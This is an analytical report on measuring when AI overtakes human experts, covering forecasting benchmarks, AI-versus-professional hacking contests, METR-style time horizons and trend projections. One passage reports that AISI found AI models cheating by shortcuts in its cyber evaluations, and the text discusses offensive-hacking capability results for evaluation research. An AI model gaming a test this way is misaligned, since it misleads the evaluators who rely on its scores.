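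Good Judgment proposes taking questions from public and private decision-makers. This would also reduce the copying problem, because many of those questions have no market price. Where a price exists, the organisers could hide it from everyone or report how much each side improved on it. A system that can search the web may still find a hidden price, so questions without a market are the cleaner test. Some of them should be conditional, such as how likely a recession would be if a central bank raised rates. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested it about a year earlier, and that experts still think it trails top superforecasters on them.

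Finally, the organisers would have to keep recruiting people. Good Judgment warns that another single round would merely "reset the clock". A small human panel every few months would probably be more useful than a large one every two years, because the organisers could then compare each new generation of AI with human forecasts from the same period.

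## Hacking and coding: can working time stand in for human skill?

A forecaster can answer a hundred questions in a season, but a professional hacker may need days for one serious attempt on a network, so contests between AI and hackers are small and rare. Many researchers instead use time horizons, which require experts only once, when the task times are set. Working time gives only a scale of difficulty, so it is less obvious how it could show AI overtaking anyone than it is with a contest, which ranks AI against particular people.

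The most realistic contest is the university network test that Lin and colleagues published in December 2025. The ten professionals each had a student's account and four days of access, and were asked to work for at least ten hours. The best AI configuration, the version of ARTEMIS that mixed several models, came second overall with nine valid findings.

### What the scoring formula decides

Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for technical complexity. The complexity points depended on how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*), each on a scale from 1 to 10. A participant who exploited the flaw earned *D* + *E*, while one who only confirmed that it existed earned *D* − 0.2*E*. For a flaw with a *D* of 2 and an *E* of 8, exploiting it earned 10 points and only confirming it earned 0.4. Oddly, participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting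 it earned fewer points the harder it was to exploit.

The table re-ranks the results using each part of the score alone. It shows how many of the ten professionals each AI set-up beat outright.

| AI set-up | Total score | Complexity only | Severity only | Number of valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
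| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second on severity and third on the other two measures. No weighting of severity and complexity would have put it first or lower than third. The weighting matters more for the humans' ranks. For example, the professional with the highest severity score came seventh of the ten on complexity, presumably because they confirmed many serious flaws without exploiting them.

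The claim that GPT-5 outperformed half the humans is less robust, because it scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and the highest-scoring professional it beat scored 53.0.

A standard benchmark would not have shown how much the scaffold mattered. On Cybench, a set of small hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of a long job, which matters little in a short exercise. Time horizons are mostly measured on short, self-contained exercises, so they could also fail to show the scaffold's effect.

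### False alarms, hourly costs and ten people

Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. The mixed version of ARTEMIS submitted 2 invalid reports out of 11, and the GPT-5 version submitted 5 out of 11. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page.

The formula ignores invalid reports, although a client would have to spend time checking them. Deducting 3 points for each one would have moved the best AI from second to third, and deducting 5 would have moved it to fourth. For comparison, a medium-severity flaw earns 3 severity points.

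AI and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS did badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that none of the professionals could, because the professionals' browsers refused to load its page. When the researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main weakness was probably in noticing where to look.

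The study's best-known cost figure, $18 an hour, belongs to the GPT-5 version. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional, based on an average American salary. Over ten hours, that works out as follows:

| | Cost per hour | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $18 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | $59 | 9 | $66 |
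| Average professional | $60 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Either of the two professionals with most findings | $60 | 13 | $46 |

By this measure, the cheap version was the best value, and the expensive one was worse value than the best people. But the figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched every AI run, and a freelance professional costs more than the equivalent salary. The researchers paid each participant a flat $2,000, or about $290 per valid finding.

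If the ten professionals were a random sample of their profession, beating nine of them would mean ARTEMIS outscores between 56% and 99.7% of professionals, and beating five would mean between 19% and 81%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the researchers recruited partly through referrals and another run of the same AI might have scored differently.

The conditions weren't quite equal either. The one professional who beat ARTEMIS had studied the network from outside before the timed test began. The researchers also say they designed a second version of ARTEMIS after analysing how one of the professionals had approached the same network. If that version is in the ranking, they partly tuned the AI on the contest itself. The network's defences were also weaker than usual, because the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

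### No rematch, but much stronger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the contest with newer models. Lin and colleagues presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2026 with the results table unchanged. The newest model in that table is GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Some later evidence comes from a November 2025 hacking competition in which human teams and AI-assisted teams attempted the same 36 challenges (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). Overall, the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio was 1.69. One human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster, however, so which side did better depends on whether teams are judged by speed or by the number of challenges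 solved.

AI working alone also did well against human teams. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 combinations of agent and model on the fresh challenges from a live competition. The best combination scored high enough to place second among the top ten human teams, with computing costs of $96.32. Some challenges that were hard for people were easy for the agents, and vice versa, which complicates any method that grades AI by human effort.

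The largest advance is in simulated networks, which testers call cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the exercise behind the British government's December warning. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, or about $11 an hour. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

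These results make some recent criticism look dated. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of what they have learned from one stage of an attack to the next. That may well be true of the systems in those studies, but a model with the same problem would be unlikely to solve Zero Energy 12 times out of 12.

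GPT-6.2 Astra would probably do much better than GPT-5 in a rematch. But a perfect record on a range doesn't show that it beats professionals, who might also have a perfect record, or finish in six hours. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also lacks a human comparison. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the test, grouped 226 challenges on real systems by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The results show that one model is better than the other, but people would have to attempt the same challenges to show whether either model has surpassed them.

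### How to calculate a time horizon

The time-horizon method starts with how long tasks take people. METR, whose version other groups have copied, pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.

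METR then runs the AI six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *P* is the AI's chance of success, the curve has the form

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *k*(ln *h* − ln *t*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which *P* is one half, and *k* measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *k* is 1. The AI then has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 33% for a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

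METR's figures refer to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works. AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

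### Why a horizon is not a crossing

The curve doesn't include the human success rate, because METR uses only the times of people who finished. In the example above, AI succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks, which are twice as long as its horizon. If only a quarter of the professionals who attempt those tasks succeed, AI does better than they do. AI could also do worse than professionals on tasks well within its horizon, as it would if they succeed on 95% of half-hour tasks.

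Anyone who uses this scale to claim that AI has overtaken human experts has to choose a task length and a success rate, and justify both. A company might decide that the danger begins when AI can reliably complete an attack that takes an expert 20 hours. That could be a sensible threshold, but it concerns what AI can do and would be the same even if every expert failed.

A long project also isn't always a long task. METR points out that a thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task, since many people could share them. The university contest was closer to a collection of short tasks than to a ten-hour one. The ten professionals made 69 valid findings in about 100 hours, or one every hour and a half, which is within GPT-5's horizon for software work. In a good scaffold, GPT-5 finished mid-table, although comparing its horizon with the contest's ten hours might have suggested that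 it would lose badly.

### Whose working time?

The times depend heavily on whom a tester hires. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, compared outside contractors with the maintainers of a code base on the same real problems. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A model with a two-hour horizon in contractor time would therefore have a horizon of 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. If horizons double about every four months, timing maintainers instead of contractors would make the measured date at which AI reaches any given horizon roughly 9 to 17 months later.

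METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire. This comparison overstates how well AI could replace a project's own programmers. Newcomers may be the right comparison for hacking, because an attacker breaking into an unfamiliar network is also new to it. Defenders know their own systems, so maintainers' times are a better basis for comparing AI with defenders. State hackers who study one target for months fall somewhere between newcomers and maintainers.

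Leaving out failures has the opposite effect. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. Suppose five people attempt a task, two finish in four and six hours, and three give up. METR would record the task as taking 4.9 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. Because that figure ignores the three people who gave up, an AI that solves the task gets too little credit.

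METR's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that few of its tasks were too hard for them. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert found in October that METR had logged no update since May.

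AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes results on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark of longer coding tasks in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would take an engineer weeks. But timing a reasonable number of engineers for several weeks each would be very expensive, so testers will increasingly have to estimate human times. The method then loses much of its advantage over asking experts how hard a task looks.

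### Hacking horizons from two groups

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, applied METR's method to hacking with ten professional practitioners. Its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid tasks matched to each person's skills. This matching gives realistic times for specialists, but no single person has to be good at everything the AI attempts. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

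*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), an earlier paper by the group's founder, estimated a time horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Going from six minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, which would take more than two years at the rate Lyptus reports, but the models were only about eight months apart. Much of the rise must therefore come from better measurement.

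One probable cause is the choice of humans. Peters had used the time of the first team to solve each competition challenge, and agreed with a reader that this could help explain the low horizons. The fastest team in a competition may need 20 minutes for a challenge that takes a typical expert two hours. The AI side also changed, and *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists as one limit of the first version that each model had only one attempt at a task.

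AISI has the same difficulty with human times, despite its greater resources. It says it timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed attempts at them. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also relies on estimates for its simulated networks, such as roughly 20 hours for a 32-step attack called The Last Ones.

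### How the token budget moves the horizon

Human times stay fixed once measured, but an AI's horizon also depends on how many tokens it may use. Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed with two million. According to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, this raised the model's 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

Part of that gain may come from trying twice. If attempts were independent and *k* were 1, a second attempt at the failed tasks would raise the horizon from 3.1 to about 7.5 hours, even without a larger token budget. The effect of a retry is probably smaller, since models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as METR found with GPT-5. Lyptus could separate the effect of retrying from that of the larger budget by running the failed tasks again with two million tokens.

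AISI provides cleaner evidence because it estimated horizons by checking which runs had succeeded within each token budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task AISI had described in this set takes 12 hours. But the horizon clearly rose with the budget, and newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones.

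Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that AI agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled humans longer. This is the best evidence that working time reflects a task's difficulty for AI as well as for people. It also means that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so results on those tasks may reflect the limit rather than the AI's ability. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

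Testers could set the cap at what a human would cost for the same task. Three hours of a professional's time costs about $180 at the rate in the university study, so an AI could spend up to $180 on a three-hour task. The horizon would then be the length of the longest tasks AI can do reliably without costing more than a human. That still isn't a crossing, but it would be easier to interpret than a horizon at two million tokens, a figure with no meaning outside the test.

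Cheating can also distort success rates. In July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An AI that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for hours of skilled work it didn't do, so its estimated horizon is too long. METR has people review suspicious runs and correct the scores. In the university contest, staff checked each reported flaw on a real system, so a shortcut would have helped only if it led to a genuine flaw.

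### An experiment that uses both methods

The choice between contests and working time depends on whether horizons can predict who wins a contest, which researchers could test directly. Lin and colleagues want to build copies of a network that others can attack repeatedly. Professionals and many AI systems could then compete on such a copy under identical conditions. Before the contest, the organisers would estimate each AI's horizon on separate exercises, at several budgets and in several scaffolds, and publish a predicted ranking.

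The organisers would need far more than ten people. If an AI beat half of a group of 100 professionals, that would place it between the 40th and 60th percentiles, whereas with ten people the range would be the 19th to the 81st. At $2,000 each, 100 participants would cost $200,000. The organisers should record which flaws each person found, how long each flaw took to find and how many people missed it. They could then plot human and AI success against task length on the same chart, and see at which lengths, if any, the AI succeeds more often.

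If the predicted ranking also held on a different network, testers could rely on horizons for most new models and run a contest only occasionally. If two scaffolds with the same horizon again finished far apart, as ARTEMIS and CyAgent did despite nearly equal Cybench scores, testers could still use horizons to compare models but would also need human opponents.

METR, Lyptus and AISI could now publish how often their experts failed at each task length, along with the time limits, at almost no extra cost. Where people and AI attempted the same tasks, readers could then compare their success rates directly.

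## Can the date of a crossing be predicted from trends?

When testers have measured AI several times on one scale, they can draw a line through the results and extend it to the human score. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for ForecastBench since October 2025, and some of its projected dates were only a few months out. The same method would have missed by half a year on Hoxhunt's phishing results. On Metaculus's contests, it would have projected AI falling further and further behind professional forecasters, shortly before AI almost caught up with them.

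### The calculation and its weak point

Let AI's score be *a* + *bt*, where *a* is its score today, *b* is its yearly gain and *t* is the number of years from now. If humans stay at *h*, the line reaches them when

*t* = (*h* − *a*) / *b*

An AI that trails experts by 10 points and gains 10 points a year will catch up in one year. If the confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 5 to 15 points, the crossing could come after 8 months or after 2 years, so it can be much later than expected but only a little earlier. With an interval from 1 to 19 points, the range is about 6 months to 10 years. If the interval includes zero, there is no latest date, because AI may never catch up.

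Overestimating the gap, *h* − *a*, shifts the predicted date by as much as underestimating it by the same amount, which isn't true of the yearly gain. If AI gains 10 points a year and trails by 5 to 15 points, the crossing is 6 to 18 months away, or 6 months either side of the 12-month estimate. Uncertainty about the gap matters more than uncertainty about the yearly gain when AI is close to the experts, and less when it is far behind.

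A straight line is also a poor fit for scores with a limit, since it eventually passes 100%. The usual remedy is to fit the line to the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. If AI went from 10% to 20% in the past year and experts score 80%, a straight line puts the crossing six years away. On the log-odds scale, AI gained 0.81 and has 2.77 to go, which would take 3.4 years at the same rate. When scores are already high, log-odds can give a later date than a straight line. An AI that went from 70% to 80% in a year would reach experts at 95% after 18 months on a straight line, but after nearly three years on log-odds.

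The limit isn't always 100%, either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats 65% as a perfect score on one hacking test, because the test's creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of its tasks are possible. By that estimate, a model that scores 60% has almost no room to improve, and a curve that levels off at 100% would predict scores that no model can reach.

### How ForecastBench's projections turned out

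In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best AI trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had scored 0.117, and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later, an improvement of 0.015. At that rate, AI would close the gap nearly 14 months after October 2025, when Grok made its forecasts. That is about November 2026, which is also the institute's estimate.

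The institute had published a similar set of projections in October 2025, so there are two to score.

| Questions | Projected in October 2025 (95% CI) | Projected in January 2026 | What the institute reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | June 2026 | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | August 2026 | One named system ranked higher in July 2026 |
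| Overall | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | November 2026 (CI January 2026 to November 2027) | Several systems "likely" at parity in July 2026 |

Taken at face value, January's predicted dates for the two question types were each a month late. October's predicted market date was four months early, and the institute moved it by five months within one quarter. That prediction's interval was the most lopsided, running from 12 months before the estimate to 33 months after it.

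The overall interval from January is more even, probably because the gap was already small. To reach superforecasters by January 2026 through faster progress alone, AI would have had to gain 0.068 points a year, more than four times the observed rate. So the early end of the interval must come mostly from uncertainty about how far ahead superforecasters were.

Different models probably led on each question type, which would explain why the three January dates have AI drawing level on one type in June and the other in August, but not overall until November. The overall score is the average of the two types, so a single AI that was level on both by August would also be level overall by then. In October 2025, according to Bastani and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 led on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions. The June and August dates would then apply to the best AI for each type, and the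 November date to a single system good at both.

### Did the reported crossings meet the projected standard?

The institute projected when the trend in the best AI scores would reach the superforecasters' score. Its July milestone on market questions was easier to reach, because a single system at the top of a crowded leaderboard may be there by luck. The data also don't rule out that Cassi's system is worse than the superforecasters.

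AI had apparently already overtaken the superforecasters once on dataset questions. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had slipped below by April as more questions resolved. Good Judgment called this noise in a small sample. The June projection was either three months or one month too late, depending on whether a brief lead counts as a crossing.

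Reporting delays also make the dates less certain. ForecastBench adds a system to its main leaderboard 50 days after the system's first forecasts. The Cassi entry that overtook superforecasters on market questions has 10 May 2026 in its name, which matches the date of a forecasting round. Its forecasts were therefore about two months old when the institute announced the result. The January calculation seems to use the date when Grok made its forecasts. If Cassi's system is dated the same way, the projected date for market questions was three months too late.

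The AI systems being tested changed too. Until October 2025, the institute ran the models itself, with basic prompts and no access to news. It then let in outside teams, who added searches and combined several models. One step in Cassi's system, which reviews any forecast that differs greatly from the market price, improved the score by nearly 0.01 points. That equals almost eight months of progress at 0.015 points a year.

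Even the yearly gain depends on how the test is set up. On market questions, Bastani and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.015 points a year when models could see the market price and 0.036 when they couldn't. A weak model that copies the price already scores well, so later models have less room to improve.

All these projections also hold the superforecasters at their 2024 level. If the superforecasters had improved by 0.005 points a year since then, they would have been 0.023 points ahead in October 2025, and AI would have been closing the gap by only 0.010 points a year. The projected crossing would move from November 2026 to early 2028.

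Within those limits, the January projections were fairly accurate. AI reached the 2024 human score within a few months of the dates the institute had named in advance.

### A line through the phishing results

In Hoxhunt's first contest, which it dates to March 2023, AI was 31% less effective than the red teams. By November 2024 it was 10% less effective, a gain of about 1 percentage point a month. At that rate, AI would have matched the red teams around September 2025, but it was already 24% ahead in March 2025.

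The projection also changes with the way the gap is measured, even though the two contests are the same.

| Measure of the gap | March 2023 | November 2024 | Projected crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoxhunt's percentages | −31% | −10% | September 2025 |
| AI's click rate divided by the humans', on a log scale | 0.69 | 0.91 | June 2025 |
| AI's click rate minus the humans' | −1.3 points | −0.2 points | March 2025 |

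The bottom row gives the right month, but this shouldn't count as a successful prediction, because nobody had a reason to prefer that measure in November 2024. A straight line also fits any two points perfectly, so the fit doesn't show how far off the line may be. And the two contests tested different kinds of AI, so the slope doesn't measure the progress of either kind.

Including the third result doesn't make the method accurate. The best-fitting line through all three of Hoxhunt's percentages crosses zero around September 2024, two months before a contest that humans won.

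### A line through the Metaculus results

Metaculus had four results by mid-2025, all from contests with a consistent design. The bot team's score against the professionals fell from −11.3 in the first to −20.03 in the last. The best-fitting line falls by 3.5 points a quarter, so the formula puts the crossing in December 2023, before the contests began. Extending the line forwards gives a score below −30 by spring 2026, but the bots scored −1.25.

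Calculating the uncertainty would have made the outcome less surprising. Based on the scatter of the four results around the line, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −9.8 to +2.8 points a quarter. At +2.8 points a quarter, the bots would have drawn level in about spring 2026. The four results were therefore compatible with both a rapid decline and what actually happened, so it would have been a mistake to infer any trend from them.

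The next trend line would have overestimated AI. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and at that pace they would have been several points ahead by summer. Instead, they scored −0.26. Wilson found the change since spring too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784), but the summer result was also too imprecise to rule out a lead of several points.

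Alexander tried a different extrapolation in July 2026, extending the trend for models without scaffolds to that month and adding nine months of progress to account for scaffolds. This put the best AI at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the top professionals, and implied parity around January 2027. Alexander noted that the nine-month estimate was itself about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low.

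By November, Alexander had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters already equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions. Alexander put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised ones and expected them to catch up with top humans by the end of 2026. By this assessment the first date was too late, but that is disputable because the professionals ranked higher individually on Metaculus.

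### Doubling times for hacking

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so researchers fit a straight line to their logarithm and express the slope as a doubling time *d*. Going from a horizon of *H*₀ to one of *H* takes

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H* / *H*₀)

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, cites hacking tests by Lyptus Research in which the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The best models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 3 hours. Reaching 40 hours, a working week, would take 3.7 doublings, which is 37 months at the slower rate (early 2029) and 21 months at the faster one (late 2027).

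Other published doubling times widen the range. They come from different task sets and success rates, so the last column shows only the effect of changing the doubling time.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for 3.7 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 37 months |
| AISI, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 30 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 21 months |
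| Peters, July 2025 | about 5 months | 19 months |
| AISI, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 18 months |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as AISI calculates it | 4.2 months | 16 months |

The starting point is just as uncertain. GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 10.5-hour horizon with a larger token budget. Starting from that figure shortens the time to reach 40 hours from 21 months to 11 at Lyptus's faster rate, because 40 hours is then fewer than two doublings away.

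Peters's early estimate shows how much the starting horizon affects the predicted date. Its doubling time was about five months, close to Lyptus's recent one, but it started from a horizon of six minutes in mid-2025. Extending that trend would have put the 40-hour horizon in early 2029, more than a year after the date from Lyptus's recent trend.

The required success rate affects how fast AI's time horizon grows as well as where it starts, so a doubling time measured at one success rate may not hold at another. Clark describes an MIT study in which workers judged AI's performance on about 3,000 kinds of office task. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of tasks on which AI succeeded half the time grew from 3 or 4 hours to a week, and the length of those on which it succeeded 70% of the time grew from a minute to an hour. Over those 15 months, the 50%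 horizon doubled roughly every four months and the 70% horizon every two and a half.

### When a new model breaks the trend

In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

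AISI had checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was a sensible way to test whether a single unusual model had produced the trend, but it couldn't show whether the next model would follow the trend. AISI also warned that its curve was not a prediction.

Epoch AI measured the jump by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitting a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The index mostly measures skill at exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI found it unclear how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding new ones, because companies also spent far more on looking for flaws after its release.

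If someone had used that line in early 2026 to project a crossing for November, the crossing might have come in April, with Mythos Preview. A projected date therefore needs a margin of at least several months, because a single strong release can bring the crossing forward even if the long-run trend is right.

The jump was also hard to see at first. Some early comparisons used benchmarks on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum, and others used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one released to selected companies in April. The gap showed up on newer, harder benchmarks. AISI also got better results from a later version of Mythos Preview, so a model can cross a threshold between versions that share a name.

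It may soon become impossible to measure how well AI does on long tasks. Neither AISI's nor METR's current tasks are long enough to confirm a 40-hour horizon, so the projections for 2027 and 2029 can't be checked until someone builds longer ones. The crossing would come later for attackers who need a model they can download. Clark quotes Lyptus's finding that the best downloadable model it tested was 5.7 months behind the leading commercial ones.

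### Have experts done better than trend lines?

People can account for things a trend line leaves out, such as a new type of model or a nearly saturated test. But most experts have predicted slower progress in AI's test scores than occurred. In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Bastani and colleagues agreed with Cowen, based on their trend line, and later results support them.

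One panel's forecasts about biology were off by more. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had matched the team by April 2025.

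The model scored about twice as high as the average virologist and beat 94% of virologists on questions within their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the test's makers say that AI had begun to surpass experts a year before they measured it. The panel's forecast was therefore wrong partly because its members misjudged what AI could already do. They had the wrong *a* in the formula, so even a perfect estimate of *b* would have given them a date that was too late.

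The institute found the same tendency in a larger tournament, for which it gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions could be scored. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did, and that AI far exceeded expectations on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

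Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and subject experts 24.6%. These figures alone don't prove that either group was badly calibrated, because events with a 10% chance should sometimes happen. The stronger evidence is that the forecasts for several test scores missed in the same direction.

Such misses were avoidable. *AI forecasting two years in* evaluates probability distributions that its author published on 17 July 2022, while the tournament was running, for the best AI scores on the mathematics and general knowledge tests by the end of June 2023. The actual scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those distributions, near the middle. These forecasts covered less than a year, whereas the tournament's covered longer periods.

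Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that in April. Todd's own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year appeared to be on track in October. On FrontierMath, though, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and AI reached 94% by September 2026.

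Todd blames two mistakes. Because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also thought too much in percentage points, even though going from 2% to 4% on a hard test can be as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The log-odds scale corrects most of the second mistake, but no formula corrects the first, because the forecaster has to decide how much history to include.

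Todd's review covers one period of fast AI progress, so it was bound to favour people who expected fast progress. The forecasts aren't independent tests either, because a general slowdown would have made most of them too high at once. Forecasters gave recent trends too little weight in this period, but that doesn't mean bolder forecasts will always be better.

Forecasts of AI's practical effects have a different record. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* scored predictions about a trial of how much AI helps people do laboratory work. Superforecasters were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts, the reverse of the 2022 result on AI. Most participants then slightly lowered their estimates of the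 risk of a human-caused outbreak, which suggests that AI had helped less than they expected. Someone who raises every AI forecast to make up for past underestimates might therefore overestimate harm, even if their forecasts of test scores are right.

### When a projected date is worth using

ForecastBench's projections were useful because the institute had scores for many models on one scale, a fixed human score, and only about a year of progress left to cover. The superforecasters' score was also well short of perfect, so a straight line was a reasonable approximation. The phishing and Metaculus series lacked these advantages. Hoxhunt had two results from different kinds of AI, and Metaculus had four noisy ones. The hacking estimates draw on hundreds of tasks, but changes in method and budget have moved them about as much as better models have.

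Researchers can test a trend before relying on it by holding out the latest year of results, projecting it from earlier years and measuring the error. They should test both the long-run slope and the recent one, and publish both predicted crossing dates if they differ. They should also define what would count as a crossing, such as a new contest whose confidence interval excludes a human lead larger than a stated margin. Without that definition, a brief lead on a leaderboard and a tie in a careful contest can both be counted as crossings.

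A projection is most useful for deciding when to measure. Recruiting experts is slow and expensive, so organisers can't run a contest for every new model, but they can prepare one for the start of the projected range. ForecastBench's overall range began in January 2026. If the institute had collected new superforecaster predictions then, instead of planning to do so in the autumn, it could have compared July's AI systems with human forecasts from the same year.
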